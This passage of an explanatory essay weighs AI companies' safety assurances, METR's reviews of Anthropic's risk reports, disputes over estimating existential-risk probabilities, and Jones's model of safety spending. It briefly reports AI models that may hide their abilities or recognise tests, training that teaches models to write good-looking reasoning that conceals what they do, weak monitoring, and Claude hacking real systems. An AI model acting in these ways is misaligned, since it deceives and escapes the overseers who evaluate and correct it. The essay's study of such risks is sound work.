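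Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, disagreed with several of the page's main assumptions but thought most of it was very good (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*). OpenAI has since published more specific material, including a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six initial reports, and a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that covers unsolved problems (OpenAI, *Research and releases*).

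### The oil company and the air-accident investigators

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared OpenAI to an oil company in March 2023. Altman had just written in his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that OpenAI was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. Alexander asked readers to imagine that ExxonMobil had listened to environmentalists and issued an excellent statement on climate change. In it, the company uses all the right phrases and promises to do whatever environmentalists recommend once climate change becomes a real threat.

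An environmentalist might be pleased at first, but would then wonder how anyone will recognise that moment, whether it has already passed, and why the company plans to keep pumping oil until it comes. The same objection applies to any promise to be careful later that doesn't define "later". AI companies have since partly answered it by publishing thresholds at which they will add safeguards, although they set those thresholds themselves.

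*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a harsher comparison, between AI companies and air accident investigators. When an engine's fan blade broke on an American airliner, investigators examined the metal, found where the crack had started, and established that the blade had been through 32,636 flight cycles. Their reports on such accidents run to nearly two hundred pages. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI companies recite "vaguely reassuring platitudes" and boast that each new model is their most aligned yet. They add that the companies have nothing like the strict numerical limits on risk that NASA and the physicist Arthur Compton adopted.

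The complaint that AI companies offer platitudes is less true than it was. METR published a detailed investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, Anthropic investigated its own models' attacks on real systems, and Anthropic's latest risk report is 186 pages long. But as Byrnes's comparison with aircraft suggested, AI companies often can't explain a model's behaviour the way investigators explain a broken part. And air-accident investigators work for the government, whereas OpenAI chose to bring in METR.

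### Promises and conduct

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, has independent experts grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people. The institute has strong views of its own, and the grades describe companies' plans and practices rather than the probability of disaster. But they suggest that even the most careful companies had no convincing plan for controlling the systems they were trying to build.

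In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise. It formed a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, and pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

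Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team would have received less computing power than the promise suggested. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to whatever it obtained later. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that fixed amount would be less than 1% of the total after three years. OpenAI also didn't publish how much the team received, so outsiders had to rely on leaks.

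A dispute in October 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It gave no further details.

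Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

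Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI acted fairly. Whoever was right, if other staff now think that talking frankly to an evaluator could get them fired, evaluators will learn less and OpenAI's assurances will be harder to check. The three researchers feared that this was already happening.

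In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton, who left that August, argues that competition makes every leading AI company spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. If he is right, a company's leaders could mean their assurances and still fail to act on them.

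### Anthropic's claim that the risk is low

Anthropic has given outsiders a good deal to check. Its August 2026 risk report, which covers models up to July 15, breaks the case for low misalignment risk into separate claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm secretly, and that the expected harm from the misbehaviour it knows about is low. It also considers it very unlikely that a model is severely misaligned in all contexts without anyone having noticed. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic thinks monitoring, restricted access and other safeguards would probably stop it in most cases.

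Anthropic has four reasons to think it hasn't missed severe misalignment of this kind. Its earlier models did not turn out to have it. Its experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause trouble suggests that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely. The training methods for these particular models were also somewhat unlikely to produce it, and Anthropic's tests did not find it. Anthropic admits that models might hide their abilities better, or recognise tests more often, than it believes. They might also misbehave only in situations that testers haven't tried. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

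Some of the disclosures are embarrassing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the protection meant to stop models from helping someone build a biological weapon. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses others, including AI agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources, and training that put pressure on models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing what it is doing. A company interested only in its image would probably not have disclosed these problems.

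In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

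They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's feedback.

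METR had seen a similar weakness before. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the original report. It was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

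### A reason that weakens as models improve

METR's reason for agreeing in October matters more than the agreement itself. The risk from misalignment can be written roughly as

**chance of dangerous misalignment × chance the AI could cause a catastrophe if it tried × chance that safeguards fail**

Suppose the chance of dangerous misalignment is 10% and safeguards would fail half the time. If the AI has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk of one is 1 in 200,000. If a later model has a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause one, the risk rises to 1 in 200, a thousand times higher, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. To keep the risk at its earlier level, the developer would have to reduce the product of the other two probabilities by a factor of a thousand.

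These numbers are invented, but capabilities have recently changed very quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through AISI's hardest simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. An assurance that relied on AI being unable to do this would have stopped being true from one model to the next. METR was already relying partly on limited capabilities when it agreed with Anthropic in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025), and a year of work on alignment and monitoring had not given it a better reason.

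Checking also takes time. METR published its October review more than three months after the last date the report covered. Because Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a review is now more likely to describe models that newer ones have already overtaken.

Alexander's question about recognising the dangerous moment has also become a practical one. People can disagree about whether a company's models have crossed a threshold even when the company has written that threshold down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

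AI companies will have to rely much more on safeguards once their models are stronger, so METR's finding would be a poor reason to stop improving safeguards now. A sceptic about safety spending could take the finding as evidence that today's safeguards achieve little, because the risk is limited mostly by the models' weak capabilities. That may be true for the models of July 2026.

### Who does the checking?

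In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and called on other companies to do the same. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank can't throw its supervisors out, whereas Anthropic can withdraw access from METR, an outside evaluator, whenever it likes. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR is another example of how close the two groups are. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

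These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well. They are less convincing as evidence that METR has been too lenient, given how severely it criticised Anthropic's reports. Very few people outside the companies have the skills for this work, and most who do will know somebody at Anthropic.

Redactions are a more immediate problem. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern that people worried about an AI race might share. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

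Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. Before auditors can check claims, companies and researchers need to produce much better evidence about what the risks are and which safeguards work.

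Her argument is directly relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027. Each company will choose its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, but financial auditors can rely on detailed accounting rules and legal duties that have developed over many decades.

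Companies have already accepted some outside checking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger of AI agents going rogue inside the companies that develop them. Whether the Accord adds much will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and publish, and on what happens to a company that fails.

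### The companies' defence, and the charge of exaggeration

Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026, after the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused the company of failing to live up to its principles. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei argues that a company at the front of the industry can show that responsible development is possible and push its competitors to improve, which he calls a "race to the top". He lists decisions that helped safety but lost Anthropic money or political goodwill: supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and blocking many biology questions.

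Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Cotra adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training in 2026 to improve safety. A purely cynical company would be unlikely to do this, especially with competitors so close behind.

Calvin's list is also substantial. Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the cases in which Claude hacked real systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later withdrew the claim. Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter better. Anthropic had all the records of these specific cases and its assurance was still wrong, though its own experiments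 exposed the mistake.

Other critics say companies exaggerate the danger. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Vance has since voiced a similar suspicion about the companies' motives. Exaggerating the danger could also help companies by making their products seem very powerful.

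Bass (2026) goes much further, alleging that organisations funding METR depend on a foundation whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock, that the same money supports alarming journalism about AI, and that warnings of doom are therefore part of a business model. A shared funder would be a reason to examine METR's work carefully, but it wouldn't show that any particular finding was false. METR's findings also fit the theory badly. It told the public that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which would tend to reduce alarm, and that the company's evidence was poor, which reflects badly on Anthropic.

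The charge of exaggeration is somewhat plausible against executives who raise alarm and then ask for rules that suit them. It is less plausible against Altman, who called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in early 2015, months before OpenAI existed. It also doesn't explain why researchers such as Hinton became more outspoken after leaving Google. And a company can benefit from talking about a real danger, as smoke alarm makers benefit from fear of fire.

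An AI company may want people to believe that AI is powerful and could be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, but is safe in its own. Commercial motives could therefore lead it to overstate the general danger and understate the danger from its own products. Amodei estimates a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, while his company rates the risk from its present models as "low". Given those motives, neither assessment deserves much weight without the evidence behind it. The two don't contradict each other, because the first covers future AI and the second covers models that existed in July.

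### Testing an assurance

A reader can ask whether an AI company's assurance includes a number, whether the speaker says what evidence would show it to be wrong, whether an outsider can check it, and whether the speaker lost anything by making it.

| Statement | Number | What would refute it | Outside checking | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's "complete B.S.", 2024 | None | Not stated | Anyone can examine his arguments | Little |
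| OpenAI's safety and alignment page, 2025 | None | Not stated | Little to check | Little |
| OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, 2023 | 20% of computing power secured by then | The team not receiving it | None | Substantial, if kept |
| Amodei's estimate for civilisation | 10–25% | Not stated | None | Some alarm, but possibly useful publicity |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | A rating in words, "low" | Partly, through its separate claims and stated limitations | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Embarrassing disclosures |

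A number is useful because "low" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another, which would make a thousandfold difference to the value of safety work. But numbers are easy to invent, so outside checking matters more. It also matters whether the company loses anything by reassuring people, because a company that loses nothing will do so whether or not the reassurance is true. The date matters too, because Anthropic's report is a good reason to worry less about the models it had in July 2026, but forecasts of catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 are mostly about models that nobody has built yet.

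## Can a risk be set aside because nobody can measure its probability?

An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but no such records exist for superintelligence. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the existential risk from AI.

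Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to justify a probability to somebody who doubts it. A forecaster can count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class, as an insurer does. People have tried this for AI using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a precise model, as a poker player can. Asteroid experts combine the two methods, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones. If neither method works, the forecaster has to rely on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers".

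Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record wouldn't make those feelings worth trusting, because track records show almost nothing about skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet under one common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

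That is a good argument against trusting a forecast of 5%, but it applies to very low forecasts too. Suppose someone gives each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a one-in-a-million chance, when the true chance of each is 1 in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that none of them happens and the forecaster's record looks perfect. We can't check the forecasts against data on present AI either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but only for current technology.

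Expert judgement can be informative even when data are scarce. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Space shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and the crews died on two of them. The engineers had only two dozen earlier flights to go on, but they knew the shuttle in detail, and nobody knows a future superintelligence that well.

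An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus argues in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating probabilities also makes forecasters accountable, because others can check who predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but predicting milestones well doesn't show who is right about the danger.

Governments have to decide whether to act on a risk even when nobody can measure its probability. A minister who closes a testing institute is acting as if the risk it removes is worth less than the institute's budget, whether or not he has estimated that risk. Price notes that risk managers normally work with imprecise and contested probabilities, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

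### An asteroid and a nuclear war

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also define a "speculative risk" as one whose true probability may be zero, and research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) includes an earlier estimate of a 2.3% chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032. That figure reflected only astronomers' uncertainty about the orbit, since the asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't.

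The probability rose at first because a growing share of the orbits that still fitted the observations ended in an impact. It peaked at 3.1% and had fallen to 0.004% by February 24, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025). ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* describes how observations from a single telescope halved the European estimate in one day.

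Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the asteroid example with a 10% forecast of nuclear war in the next decade. That number mostly reflects the unpredictability of events, which more observation is unlikely to resolve. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, because it depends on assumptions about how AI will work, and research might show those assumptions to be false.

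The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war and an AI catastrophe each a probability of either 0% or 100%. Learning facts that nobody outside Beijing knows today, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could also change the nuclear forecast drastically. The group accepts that the probability of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate, but sees this as only a difference of degree.

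It probably goes too far in calling the distinction incoherent, since research can settle some questions better than others. But Narayanan and Kapoor's examples show that a speculative risk needn't be hard to measure. Astronomers used a precise model to calculate YR4's impact probability, whereas forecasts of nuclear war are largely guesswork. Calling misalignment speculative therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody can measure its probability, and neither claim implies that the probability is small.

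The distinction does show when research is worth paying for. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some danger is real, and protection against it costs $100 billion. If a $1 billion study could settle the question, governments would pay for the study first and have only a 2% chance of needing the protection, for an expected total of $3 billion instead of $100 billion. This works only if the study finishes early enough to build the protection.

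The astronomers behaved in much this way. YR4 was at most 300 feet across, far too small to threaten humanity, but IAWN notifies the world of any such asteroid with at least a 1% chance of impact. Observatories kept tracking it and NASA scheduled time on the James Webb Space Telescope, but nobody launched a spacecraft to deflect it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that they want the same policy for AI, with closer study before anything drastic. But the astronomers knew exactly what to measure and had nearly eight years before the possible impact, whereas AI researchers have no agreed test for whether a superintelligence would be controllable and don't know when they will need one.

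### "Therefore, it'll be fine"

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Scott Alexander named the common mistake of concluding that the future will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He accused the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, of arguing this way about AI.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, recommended "radical agnosticism". He wrote that nobody can foresee the results of AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press would do. In his view, people who keep arguing about extinction wrongly convince themselves that the future is predictable, and they become steadily more pessimistic because destruction is so easy to describe. He regards extinction as a distant possibility, like every other specific future.

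But he had other reasons for going ahead, which are open to disagreement but not fallacious. He thought the stability of recent decades was ending whatever anyone did about AI, so standing still wasn't an option. He also thought AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that China might lead if America waited. He supported alignment research and had funded some of it. In a later interview, which he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and were too willing to give up freedom.

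Alexander's criticism is stronger against the specific claim that uncertainty makes extinction unlikely. One of the three defences of that claim he considers is that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the base rate is about zero. He answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which would put the base rate near 100%. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", and neither side can win it without arguing that its comparison is the better one.

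Listing a hundred possible futures, only one of which is extinction, doesn't make extinction unlikely, because anyone can lengthen the list by splitting the pleasant futures into smaller pieces. A lack of proof doesn't make the probability of a danger zero either. Alexander recalls that early in 2020, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet done the studies.

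Alexander's rule for total ignorance, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, isn't much better. A person who knew nothing about AI could not give 50% each to AI killing everyone, ruling everyone and making everyone rich, because only one of these can happen and the probabilities would add up to 150%. Ignorance doesn't support a high number any more than a low one, so Alexander's 33% and Cowen's "distant possibility" both need positive arguments.

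The AI Futures Project, which Alexander belongs to, takes its main example from the same period. On March 3, 2020, Cowen himself described two schools of thought about COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes fast and that the worst forecasts relied on too many unproven assumptions. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, but wrote that his concerns were rising. The growthers were right, and the AI Futures Project thinks that dismissing speculative risks repeats the base-raters' mistake.

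One pandemic can't show that growthers are usually right. The group concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. People assessing COVID-19 also had case counts and a long history of earlier pandemics to work from, which they lack for AI catastrophe. The example does show how much harm can result from treating the probability of an unproven danger as zero when preparations have to start early.

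It's less clear that Narayanan and Kapoor made this mistake. The AI Futures Project admits that the two never explicitly tell policymakers in their essay to neglect speculative risks, and that this reading is an interpretation. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us".

### The chance that the argument is wrong

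Some people do claim to know that a risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why such confidence is hard to earn. When an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance, that is its chance if the argument is sound. To get the real probability, one has to include the chance that the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

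**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument is 99% likely to be sound, and the risk would be 5% if it weren't. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.99, or about one in a million. The second is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake.

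Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

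Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from an American collider below 2 in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3% chance that the argument failed somewhere. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even lower figure from Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. He put the probability that it would cause a black-hole disaster below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. That may be a reasonable result for a calculation, but nobody should be that confident that the calculation contains no mistake.

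This method's weakness is that somebody has to supply the 5%. Anyone can make an imaginary danger look serious by assuming a large risk if the reassuring argument fails. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, and reply that nobody knows how a dropped pencil could destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A flaw in an argument that dropping the pencil is safe would therefore barely change the risk.

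A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. The American collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk was. After correcting for this, the researchers still put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

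A second, independent argument for safety also lowers the estimated risk. If each argument is 99% likely to be sound and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. In the example above, the total risk then falls from 500 in a million to about 6 in a million. Someone with an argument that doom is 99.9% certain should likewise lower that figure to allow for error. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of around 10%.

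AI is much more like the collider than the pencil. Researchers have described ways it could cause a catastrophe, and many leading scientists take them seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale" than slightly wrong. Anyone who relies on their argument should therefore worry about the second term of the formula.

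A sceptic's overall forecast, such as the 0.12% median from the 2023 project, should already include the chance that his reasoning is wrong, so adding that chance would count it twice. But he can use the formula to check how confident he is in his reasoning. Suppose he would accept the other side's 20% if his reasoning failed. To forecast 0.12%, he must put the chance of that failure at 0.6% at most, which is very confident on a question that well-informed people argued about for eight weeks without agreeing.

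### Who has to prove what?

Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the risk aside. His rule, "big bang, low bar", is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

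Requiring AGI to meet this limit before anyone builds it would amount to a ban, as would requiring proof that it is safe. It is more reasonable to require that the risk meet the limit before anyone ignores it altogether. Price is mostly concerned with people who ignore the risk, such as the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 dismissed talk of AI doomsday as fearmongering.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on people who want to restrict AI. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't take away freedoms because of a belief that a reasonable person could reject. A government that requires a licence to develop certain models has to justify this to people who consider extinction a fantasy. It needs less justification to fund defences. A mistaken research grant wastes taxpayers' money, while a mistaken ban deprives people of products and livelihoods and may leave a few favoured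 companies in control of the technology.

Their 2024 essay examined why forecasts might be too high but not why they might be too low because, they explained, advocates were using high forecasts to justify restrictions and nobody was using low ones in this way. But a low forecast deserves the same scrutiny if officials use it to justify cutting safety work.

These two positions are more similar than they seem. Price also mentions criminal courts, where the prosecution has to prove its case because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. The burden of proof depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, so halting all AI development needs a very strong case, while a modest one is enough for hiring more government testers.

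Concern for freedom can also support restrictions, however, because a company that builds a dangerous AI imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. The AI Futures Project also doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about AI entrenching discrimination would pass their own test, since people disagree about that too. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk. They give reasons, including that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few models with shared flaws, but their claim is also a judgement made without a reference class or a precise model.

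### Policies for either future

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that governments should not "do nothing" about existential risk, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. As a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out, they oppose only safety laws they consider too aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call for more funding for research on AI risks, including how criminals use AI, about which little is known. They also recommend early-warning systems and rules requiring developers of high-stakes AI to disclose more. They have been planning to turn their ranking of AI agents into a system that shows when agents become capable of transforming parts of the real world.

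In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that research on it deserves investment. They wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that it would be dangerous for a company to make very rapid AI progress in secret.

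The reliability objection, as its best-known defenders use it, would therefore move safety work towards research, disclosure and defence, and away from limits on who may build AI. It doesn't support closing a testing institute, because testing is one way to replace guesses with evidence.

A shared list cannot settle every choice. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to keep releasing open models, so that defenders have them and power stays dispersed, but they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The two sides still disagree about how far other safeguards can make up for a failure of alignment.

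In the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if AI as capable and adaptable as the best humans at virtually everything arrives within a decade. That hasn't happened. But both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, and by the autumn of 2026 it was solving famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised policymakers to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changed, and that advice is more pressing now.

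## How small must the probability be before spending on safety stops paying?

A government setting a safety budget needs to know how low the risk must be before the right budget is zero. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work this out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

He begins with the $10 million that American regulators will spend to prevent one expected death. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. American GDP is about $85,000 a person, so a country facing a 1% chance of extinction should be willing to give up more than a year's output to eliminate it. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

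As a precedent, Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, by working and going out less, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim this was the right amount. Americans were also reacting to a disease that was already killing people, which is easier than paying to prevent something that has never happened.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. Actual spending would remove only part of it, so Jones built a model that accounts for this.

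### Jones's model

People in the model give up part of their income for some years, and then AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The more they have spent by then, the lower the chance that it does. If they spend a share *s* of GDP every year for *T* years, the remaining risk is

**δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)<sup>sT</sup>]**

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| δ: chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
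| φ: share of that chance that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ: share of the removable part that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| T: years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Value of a life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption | $5–15 million |
| Weight given to future generations | None | None |

For example, spending one year's GDP makes *sT* equal to 1. Spending can affect only half of the 1% risk, and this amount removes half of that portion, so the total risk falls to 0.75%. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year and assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already consume.

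The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar would cost people as much as it gained them. Jones calculated it for the baseline and then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
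| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to people who haven't been born. If safety work is more effective than in the baseline, the best budget falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is then needed to achieve most of the risk reduction.

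Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. It was zero in 33.1% of runs.

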